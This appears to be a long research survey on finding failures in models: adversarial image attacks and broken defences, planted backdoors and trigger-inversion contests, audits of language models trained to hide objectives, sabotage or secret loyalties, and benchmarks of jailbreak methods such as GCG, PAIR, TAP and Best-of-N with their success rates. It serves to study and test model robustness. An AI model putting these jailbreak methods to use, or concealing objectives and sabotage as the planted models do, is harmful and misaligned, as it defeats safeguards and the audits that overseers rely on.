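Part of the gradient attack's poor performance may come from the test setup. The standard solver has no usable gradient, so Theau and Ducoffe replaced it with a substitute that does. On 1,000 images the two solvers had similar median errors (201 and 238 metres), but the substitute was much more erratic when the network placed the corners badly, which are the cases an attacker looks for. They also assigned a fixed error of 5,000 metres whenever the network lost the runway, and the gradient can't be used to predict such a jump.

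The global search is as generic as the gradient attack, since it assumes only that the error doesn't change too abruptly. As with the rotated photographs, the specialist knowledge is in the search space. Theau and Ducoffe chose angles of up to 5 degrees to represent ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, and 30 degrees because airliners rarely bank more steeply than that.

### Changing individual pixels

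Gradients work much better when the attacker can change every pixel slightly. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value, which people hardly notice. The standard attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), takes a step that raises the loss, resets any value that has passed the limit to the limit, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues note that in earlier experiments of this kind, attacks that ended at different local maxima reached similarly high losses, so the starting point mattered little.

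An attack can succeed with an inaccurate gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (*Prior Convictions*, 2018) gave an attack the correct direction of change for a random 20% of the values in an ImageNet picture and random directions for the rest. A single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of pictures. Such a picture has 268,203 values, so even a slight bias towards the right direction adds up.

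*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used AutoAttack to show that PGD can still fail badly. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning for the particular model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of the four succeeds.

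Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers on defences and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that needed much more computation. Many of the original evaluations had also used generic attacks, so better and more varied generic attacks account for much of the difference.

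The variety was important because three of the four attacks failed badly at least once. One model's accuracy was 89.5% under the first version of PGD and 0% under the second. The main difference was the loss. The first version used cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any predicted label. The model then looks robust to a cross-entropy attack but is as easy to fool as before.

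Croce and Hein's alternative loss, in its basic form, is

−(*z*_correct − *z*_rival) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃),

where *z*_correct is the score of the correct label, *z*_rival is the highest score of any other label, and *z*₁ and *z*₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The formula is generic, since it runs on any classifier with enough classes, but it also contains a lesson from earlier attacks that had failed for this reason.

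AutoAttack soon became a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists more than 120 defended models, with each one's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate. The paper also automates the choice of attacks for the ensemble, which Croce and Hein had made by hand. But adding more pixel attacks doesn't extend the search beyond pixel changes. An MNIST model trained to resist pixel changes kept an accuracy of 88.5% under AutoAttack, while a similar model kept only 1.2% when Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted its input images.

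### A defence that hid its weakness

One defence, *k-winners-take-all*, was meant to make gradients useless. An ordinary neural network typically passes on every positive value in a layer, but this defence passes on only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values get through, so the output jumps. The designers tested the defence with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, among others. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version also trained on attacked pictures, a technique called *adversarial training*.

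In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to succeed by chance. They then plotted the loss close to an unaltered image. Within a change of 0.1% to the image, the loss repeatedly stayed roughly constant for a short stretch and then jumped to a new level. The gradient gave the slope within one of these stretches but no information about the next.

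This suggested that the general trend might still be useful. They estimated it by averaging over 20,000 random changes around the current image, moved in that direction, and repeated this 100 times. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the original attack had made the model look robust when it wasn't. The defence had also cancelled the benefit of adversarial training, which gives some protection when used alone.

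The successful attack used no special facts about the winning units. It relied on averaging, a general technique that Tramèr and colleagues knew they needed because they understood the defence. The attack also took about two million evaluations per image, far more than the original test used.

AutoAttack's results on another network with the same defence support this explanation. The two gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. When Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's query limit and gave it ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures. A generic search could therefore find most of these failures, but only if it was the right kind and had enough time.

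### Tailored attacks against a fixed ensemble

*k*-winners-take-all was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, 12 for images and one for speech recognition. All came from leading conferences, and almost all of the original papers included some form of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues substantially weakened every one. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked against all 13 and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Nasr and colleagues later had similar success against defences for language models.

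Croce and Hein published AutoAttack a month later and tested it on four of the same defences, which provides a rough check on that conclusion. Each pair of figures in the table gives the accuracy under the original kind of attack, then under the new one.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-winners-take-all | 52.4% → 18.5% | 50.0% → 0.16% |
| A new training loss | 31.4% → 0% | 24% → under 0.5% |
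| An ensemble of deliberately diverse models | 30.4% → 0% | 48.4% → 0% |
| Random deletion and reconstruction of pixels | 40.8% → 18.2% | 35% → 15% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 52.8% → 26.3% | 50% → 32% |

The two groups didn't always use the same networks or limits, so differences of a few points mean little. The tailored attack was clearly stronger only against *k*-winners-take-all. Against the other three defences, a fixed ensemble did about as well as attacks designed by experts who had studied each defence. Croce and Hein did, however, make one general adjustment for defences that involve randomness, averaging each gradient over 20 runs.

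Most of the tailored attack's success against the ensemble of diverse models came from better settings, which a generic attack could also have used. The original test used only ten steps for its main gradient attacks. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and three repetitions lowered it to 7%. They then added a different attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture and works back towards the original. That brought accuracy down to 5%, and a few repetitions brought it to zero.

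Knowledge of the defence mattered more when the defence could reject suspicious images. One such defence adds random noise to an image and checks how the class scores change. PGD tends to produce images that the model labels wrongly with abnormally high confidence. Attacks that seek the smallest change produce images whose label flips back when noise is added. The defence catches both kinds, and its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

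Tramèr and colleagues therefore changed the objective. They chose an ordinary picture from another class and made the attacked picture produce the same class scores, instead of pushing the model towards any wrong label. The basic detector caught only 17% of these attacks, and none once the researchers also averaged over the noise. AutoAttack's objectives take no account of a detector, which makes them misleading in the search-theory sense, and more steps would probably produce more pictures that the detector rejects.

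Not every defence collapsed. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one that used adversarially trained models as detectors, and lowered the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of the other from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. They thought a much larger drop was unlikely, but stressed that such an estimate is always empirical.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of defences that adaptive attacks later broke. It finds that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that it scales poorly to large models and its protection against one kind of input change doesn't carry over to others. By its account, no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

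### What two priors save

Ilyas and colleagues measured the value of prior knowledge more directly. Their black-box attacker gets only the loss for each picture it submits. It can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the loss changes. Changing one pixel value at a time would take 268,204 queries per gradient, so attackers test random directions and combine the results.

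The best existing method of this kind was natural evolution strategies (NES). Ilyas and colleagues proved that it is very close to the best possible method if nothing is known about the gradient in advance. As the no-free-lunch theorem would suggest, any large improvement had to come from prior knowledge. They used two facts:

- **Time prior:** The gradient changes little from one step of an attack to the next. On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, successive gradients typically scored about 0.9. The attacker can therefore start each estimate from the last one.
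- **Image prior:** Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours. The attacker can therefore treat a square tile of pixels as one unit, which cuts the number of unknowns by the number of pixels in the tile.

The test used 10,000 ImageNet pictures, with a limit of 10,000 queries for each. These are the results when the attack limits the change to each pixel:

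| Attack | Pictures not broken | Average queries when successful | Average queries on pictures that NES broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, no prior | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Time and image priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Together, the two priors cut failures almost fivefold and, on the pictures that NES could break, cut queries about 2.5-fold. When the limit applied to the total size of the change instead, failures fell from 34.4% to 15.5%, and queries on the pictures that NES broke fell from 2,938 to 999. The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because, apart from tuning, they differ only in the image prior.

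On the images that NES broke, the attack with the time prior uses 30% fewer queries than NES. Its average in the middle column is slightly higher than that of NES because it also breaks harder images, which take more queries.

NES broke 77.8% of the pictures and the attack with both priors broke 95.4%, so at least 17.6% were broken only by the attack with priors and at most 4.6% only by NES. Both attacks search the same space, so NES might well break many of the pictures it missed if it had more than 10,000 queries. Here the priors mainly reduce the number of queries needed, whereas rotating pictures exposed failures that pixel attacks couldn't reach.

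The priors also take very little effort to apply, and people can reuse them on any classifier of ordinary photographs because they describe pictures and gradients in general, not a particular model's weaknesses. An attacker who moved to text would have to replace the image prior, since neighbouring words don't resemble each other the way neighbouring pixels do.

### Agents that write the attacks

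If tailoring an attack takes expert time, an AI agent that could do the work would change how much of that time is needed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could do it on 75 implementations of image defences: 51 from real research code and 24 from a course that rewrites known defences as clear exercises. The agent could read and run the code, and had to alter images so that the model's accuracy fell to less than half its normal level.

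General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that follows the procedure a human expert would use. It gets the defended model to run, makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and then repeats the step many times. With this plan, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defences (21%) and 13 of the 24 exercises (54%). The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises (75%) but at most nine of the real defences. The attacks cost 51 cents per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1.

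The four-step plan was a prior that people had written in, and the agent succeeded only when it had the plan. Giving the agent the paper that described a defence didn't improve its results, and giving it a published attack on that defence made little difference. The agent usually got stuck before it could use this information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and the full attack worked on 11. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

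Most of the failures were therefore ordinary software problems, and coding agents have improved greatly since these models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the success rates don't show what current agents can do. A few failures had more to do with the search itself. When a defence's gradient pointed in a useless direction, as with *k*-winners-take-all, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. Tramèr and colleagues had solved that problem by plotting the loss and working out why the attack was failing.

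## Experiments with planted faults

AutoAttack could show that earlier tests had missed failures, but not how many failures it missed itself. When researchers plant the faults, they know what testers should find and can count what testers miss. They can also include models without the fault and count the false alarms. Benchmarks for fuzzers use planted bugs in the same way.

Many planted faults are *backdoors*. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular feature, the *trigger*, appears in its input. Researchers usually create a backdoor by *data poisoning*, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the wrong output.

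### Twelve triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, four of each type in the table.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: a small image pasted into the picture | A smiley emoji turns any picture into a "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
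| Style: the whole picture redrawn in some texture | Elephant skin turns any picture into "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature: an ordinary object in the scene | A fork turns any picture into a "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers each worked on only one class of picture. Adding a strawberry to a picture of a red wolf, for example, made the classifier label it a goose. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would give little sign that anything was wrong.

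Casper and colleagues then tried nine *feature synthesis* methods, which generate pictures that push the classifier towards a chosen label. A person looks at the pictures and tries to work out what the trigger is. The methods all started from the wrong label that the trigger produces, so nobody had to search through all 1,000 labels. They differed mainly in the kinds of picture they were likely to produce:

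- TABOR penalises large alterations, so it favours small, compact triggers.
- The adversarial patch method starts from random pixels and favours smooth patches that still work when moved or transformed.
- Four versions of feature visualisation look for pictures that strongly activate certain neurons. Two use the output neuron for the wrong label and two use neurons deeper inside the network. Within each pair, one version builds the picture out of waves (a Fourier representation) and the other uses a small pattern-generating network.
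- Two versions of robust feature-level adversaries adjust an image generator, which brings in a learned prior about what pictures look like.
- SNAFUE uses only patches from real images. It picks those that the classifier represents most like the synthetic patches, and keeps the ones that fool it best.

Each method produced 100 pictures for each trigger, and 100 people saw the best ten and chose the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

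The best methods were SNAFUE, the two that used an image generator, and the output-neuron visualisation that used a pattern-generating network. With each of these, people gave the right answer no more than half the time on average, and no method recovered the style triggers. The group that saw the pictures from every method did best, but its lead was not statistically significant, and it had far more pictures to work from.

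The two output-neuron visualisations come close to a fair test of a prior, because they share an objective but differ in how they build the picture. The version with the pattern-generating network was among the best methods, while the Fourier version was among the worst. The useful assumption was about pictures in general, like the image prior of Ilyas and colleagues, not about this classifier's faults.

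TABOR's prior didn't fit the larger triggers that Casper and colleagues planted. They reproduced its original success on triggers of a few pixels, but it did badly on the larger ones even after they retuned it.

They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most influence the classifier's decision. These tools need a picture that already contains the trigger. Even when given one, most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

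TrojAI, a programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2019, provides further evidence for combining methods. Teams built detectors to tell models with backdoors from clean ones, and the organisers tested the detectors on models the teams had never seen. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from one team. They describe *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a model to the input that sets off its backdoor, as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

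### A contest to find backdoors in language models

Trigger inversion is harder for text because there are so many possible strings. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) ran a contest on this problem with five versions of the language model Llama 2 7B. They had trained each version to refuse harmful requests but also planted a secret string that switched off the refusals when added to the end of any request.

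The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, that it worked on any request, and that the string that triggered it was 5 to 15 tokens long. They had a reward model that scored how safe each reply was, which gave them an objective. A month before the deadline, the organisers also told them that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The top two of the 12 valid entries, from a team called TML and from Krystof Mitka, relied on another assumption. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. All five models came from the same base model, so a token was probably part of the trigger if its embedding in one model differed unusually from its embedding in the others. There are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings. For four of the models, TML's filter left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens, which make fewer than a billion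 such strings, so a simple random search could find good ones. Mitka also used the hint about English, guessing the missing words when the candidate tokens looked like parts of a phrase.

The third-place team, Cod, used a more generic search. It generated new strings from its best ones with a genetic algorithm and improved them with greedy coordinate gradient. In the table, lower scores mean more harmful replies. The last row gives the best score in each column among the other entries.

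| Entry | All five models | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 12.0 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Planted trigger | −37.7 | −5.2 | −7.5 |
| TML | −33.4 | −7.1 | −6.7 |
| Krystof Mitka | −29.7 | −5.2 | −7.3 |
| Cod | −20.4 | −4.9 | 0.3 |
| Best of the others | −19.1 | −6.0 | −1.2 |

On model 5, only the two entries that compared embeddings came close to the planted trigger. Mitka's string was the trigger without its final exclamation mark. The teams had no common computing budget, so more time might have helped the others, but the gap is large.

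Model 4 gave a different result. The embedding assumption led Mitka to the exact planted string. TML noticed that this model tended to refuse in the same words each time, and used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. The resulting string shared no tokens with the planted one and produced more harmful replies. It apparently exploited a weakness that nobody had planted.

Rando and colleagues caution that defenders will rarely have several models that share a base and contain different backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, instead relied on an assumption about how backdoors get into models. They found that models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so their scanner generates text from a model with almost no prompt, using 510 sampling settings, and looks for recurring strings. It then tests whether any of these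 strings changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger, such as reducing attention to the rest of the prompt and making the output more predictable.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But its assumption seems to fail when the trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption on a backdoor that responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

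### Auditing for hidden behaviours

A tester looking for a backdoor knows what kind of fault to expect, but in an *auditing game* the testers have to discover both what is wrong with the model and when it goes wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this aim. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

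People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that replayed the game many times. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, often because it fixated on an early theory. When many agents investigated in parallel and shared their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and *interpretability* tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

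Anthropic also built an agent that looks for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The two agents faced different faults, so their scores don't show whether searching broadly works better than following up a theory.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues provide a better comparison in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours, each in four models trained in different ways, for a total of 56. One behaviour was flattering the user, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and had ten guesses at the behaviour each time.

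| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, plus one of the same three, run in automatic batches | 51.6% to 58.0% |

The three special ways of prompting were choosing the first words of the model's reply, having the model write the user's message, and having it continue plain text. They hardly helped when the agent used them by hand but helped a great deal when another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, so breadth seems to have mattered more than the agent's own choice of tests. However, the limit on each investigation didn't count the tools' output, and the batches gave the agent many more replies to examine. Some of the gain may come from this extra output.

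Petri is an automated auditor that turns short scenario descriptions into whole conversations. Its 106 standard scenarios contain a prior, since people wrote them and mostly chose high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. This prior helped the agent detect one fault but hindered it with another. With Petri's transcripts, the agent detected models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone, but it detected models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, against 60 with chat alone.

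Petri's transcripts changed how the agent used its time without removing anything from its search space, since it could still chat freely with the model. In runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used the questions to test theories suggested by Petri. A task-specific prior can therefore make a tester less likely to find other faults, even when it is free to look for them.

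The agent rarely identified the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers through chat alone. When it had such a model write batches of user messages, the model often wrote as someone who worked at Anthropic, presumably because its training examples had contained such users. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another.

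How the researchers planted a behaviour also had a large effect on the agent's success. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and others from example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

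A search can also produce clear evidence that nobody notices. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. They mixed these with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which classified all five correctly within two hours.

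Petri's final report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts of the other two contained open sabotage, and the summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged it. But the benign models also misbehaved fairly often, so the averages didn't distinguish them from these two saboteurs, and the final report omitted the evidence of sabotage. Petri's search worked, but its method of combining thousands of verdicts failed.

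### Giving auditors more information

Planted faults also let researchers keep the fault fixed and vary what the tester knows. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. They tested the models with five black-box techniques, such as asking direct questions and choosing the first words of the model's reply, and wrote different prompts for each level of tester knowledge.

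Auditors exposed the model's secret loyalty only when they knew which politician it favoured, and even then in just 29 of 600 replies. They found nothing when they knew only that models can have hidden objectives, only that models can have secret loyalties, or the circumstances that brought out the behaviour, with 600 replies in each case.

Knowing the politician helped even less with three models trained on a smaller share of poisoned examples. Only 2 of 450 replies exposed the fault, although these models showed the behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of conversations designed to bring it out.

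Lamerton and Roger also gave Petri both the name and the circumstances. Petri then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model gave similar replies 70% of the time before any of this training. The more an auditor knows about a suspected fault, the easier it is to write a leading test that a normal model would also fail. Without the untrained models for comparison, the result could have looked like a successful detection.

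In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of knowledge. Their auditor suspects a behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it. The auditor briefly trains the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, changing only a small share of its parameters. A model that already has the hidden behaviour should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

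In the first test, ten different attacks using ordinary prompting produced the hidden behaviours equally often in five models that had them and five matched models that did not. The brief training distinguished the two models in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours.

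The method works only if the auditor suspects the right fault, so it can't replace a broad search for unknown faults. But the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger. Working out which situation triggers a backdoor seems harder, even when the auditor knows what the backdoor makes the model do. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this, and their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

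### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Planted faults are probably easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the wrong output. In Rando and colleagues' contest, a quarter of the training data was poisoned, although an earlier study had found that 5% was enough. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal workings, which may not happen when a fault develops more gradually.

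A planted backdoor can leave very clear traces in a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that correctly named part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors by examining a small model's weights, without running the model. A backdoor can also respond to more inputs than its designer intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in one very small model. The failure region is then much larger than the full trigger suggests, so a search is more likely to hit it.

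However, someone who plants a fault can also hide it, as in the hardest AuditBench models. The method that read triggers from the weights failed on all 16 models trained to defeat it. Nobody designs an accidental fault to evade the auditor. So neither a poor score on deliberately hidden faults nor a good score on crude backdoors shows how well a method would find accidental faults.

The most direct check is to try a method both on behaviours a model is known to produce and on behaviours it isn't. Kane and colleagues applied theirs to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a publicly available model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. An earlier large search had found prompts that produced these false claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When they let 5% of the adjustable values change, the false claims reached 64% of the level produced by unrestricted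 training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. This is encouraging, but they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

The planted faults also don't always match the faults a model actually has. Planted behaviours vary in strength, and Kane and colleagues chose their seven AuditBench models partly for how clearly each showed its behaviour. A tester who misses a planted fault may be looking at a model that barely has it. Models can also have faults that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that clean models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass, that detectors flag as backdoors. A scoring system would count such a finding as a false alarm, even if an attacker could exploit the shortcut.

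Testers in these experiments usually know that there is something to find. The agents in AuditBench had to make ten guesses, and every model in Rando and colleagues' contest had a backdoor. A company's red team doesn't know whether there is a fault to find and may stop after a few days without a result. Treutlein and colleagues included benign models, which helps, but their auditor still knew which kind of fault to look for.

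The choice of faults can also decide which method performs best. The no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to expect a ranking of methods on one set of faults to hold for another, and TABOR's results show how much the ranking can change. Reese and colleagues found that detectors in TrojAI easily became too specialised to the models supplied for a particular round. Anthropic developed and tested its investigating agent on the same auditing game, and acknowledges that this may make the results unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many ways, since nobody knows which training methods produce faults most like those of future systems.

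## Benchmarks and ablations of jailbreak search

Jailbreak studies attack weaknesses that developers have tried to train away, unlike AuditBench and the backdoor contest, which used faults that researchers had planted. Researchers have compared dozens of ways of finding these weaknesses. Most of the comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, so success rates from before 2025 are a poor guide to current systems. The differences between methods are still informative, especially in an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part of a method and keeps the rest.

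### Where the methods keep their knowledge

GCG adds a suffix of about 20 tokens, usually gibberish, to a harmful request, and optimises the suffix so that the model begins its reply by agreeing. That target is almost the only part of the method based on how language models fail. GCG is slow. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that it took 20 minutes per attack on a small model, using a data-centre GPU.

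Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) relies on a learned prior. An attacking language model writes a jailbreak, receives the target's reply and a judge's score, and tries again. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) does the same but explores several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 26 model calls per request for PAIR and between 632 and 762 for TAP. Both succeeded 60% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, while on GPT-4o TAP succeeded 66% of the time and PAIR 53%. Across four models, TAP's success rate was never more than 13 percentage points above PAIR's.

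Other attacks start from a human theory. Wei and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), traced jailbreaks to two causes. With *competing objectives*, something the model can do conflicts with its safety goals. With *mismatched generalisation*, the model has an ability that its safety training didn't cover, such as reading a little-used language. They wrote attacks by hand to exploit both causes and often succeeded against GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) has a language model rewrite harmful requests using a list of techniques that people use to persuade each other.

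### Random variation

The simplest method searches at random, and its only prior is that the request should stay readable after it is altered. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly scrambled letters and changed capitals in a request, sent it, and repeated this until a judge model flagged a harmful reply or the tries ran out. With up to 10,000 tries per request, the method drew harmful replies to 89% of 159 requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With up to 100 tries, the rates were still 50% and 41%.

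Resending a request unchanged can also break a model, so Hughes and colleagues compared this with random variation. With 500 tries per request, random variation succeeded on between 24% and 68% of requests on three models, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for plain repetition. But when the researchers resent an altered request that had succeeded, it worked only about 20% of the time.

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, random variation did far better than the learned priors. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to this model, and TAP succeeded on 5% with 723 calls. The studies used different judges, and Hughes and colleagues counted a reply as a success even if it gave only part of the harmful information. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. An attacking model tends to write fluent prose, which safety training may cover best.

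Hughes and colleagues also added a prior to the random search with *many-shot jailbreaking*, which puts a long series of examples, in which a model complies with harmful requests, before the real request. With this prefix, reaching 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 274 tries instead of about 6,000. The prefix therefore saves money only if each try costs less than about 22 times as much as a try without it, and a long series of examples could offset much of the saving.

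The success rate rose so regularly with the number of tries, *N*, that Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law:

−log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*).

A forecast based on only the first 1,000 tries predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points, but consistently underestimated the highest ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve of success rate against number of tries is a clean power law. Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, and averaging over them can produce a curve that looks like a power law. It is therefore risky to forecast success rates for far more tries than were tested.

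### HarmBench

Before 2024, nearly every paper on automated jailbreaking tested its method in its own way. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench as a common test, with 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text-only, and a fixed judge for each type. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that no attack was best on every model. Each attack did badly on at least one model, and none of the models held up against all the attacks. Larger models in the same family were no harder to break.

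*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results for each model. Zephyr 7B has light safeguards, and R2D2 is a closely related model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.8% | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 32.5% | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| PAIR | 9.3% | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 9.3% | 66.5% | 60.8% |
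| Five persuasion techniques | 2.7% | 32.9% | 24.3% |

GCG's average success rate on Llama 2 is 23 points higher than TAP's, so it must have done better than TAP on at least 23% of the requests. On R2D2, TAP must have done better than GCG on at least 55%. So each method finds failures that the other misses, but on different models. A team that tested R2D2 only with GCG would have thought it the safest model, although TAP broke R2D2 almost as often as Zephyr. GCG's suffixes even succeeded less often on R2D2 than plain requests did.

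Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training a model against one kind of attack may not protect it from others. So once developers have trained a model against a particular search, that search's failure to find jailbreaks is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Adding a search to a handwritten template

Andriushchenko and colleagues combined human knowledge with a generic search and reported many of the steps separately. They first wrote a template, a fixed set of instructions that can hold any harmful request, and tested it alone. They then added a 25-token suffix and improved it by *random search*, which changes a few neighbouring tokens at a time and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. Finally, they started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

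The table shows how many of 50 requests each version jailbroke, as judged by GPT-4. A dash marks a step that was not reported separately or not needed.

| Model and template | Template alone | With random search | With a reused suffix too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
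| GPT-4o, rewritten template | 72% | – | 100% |
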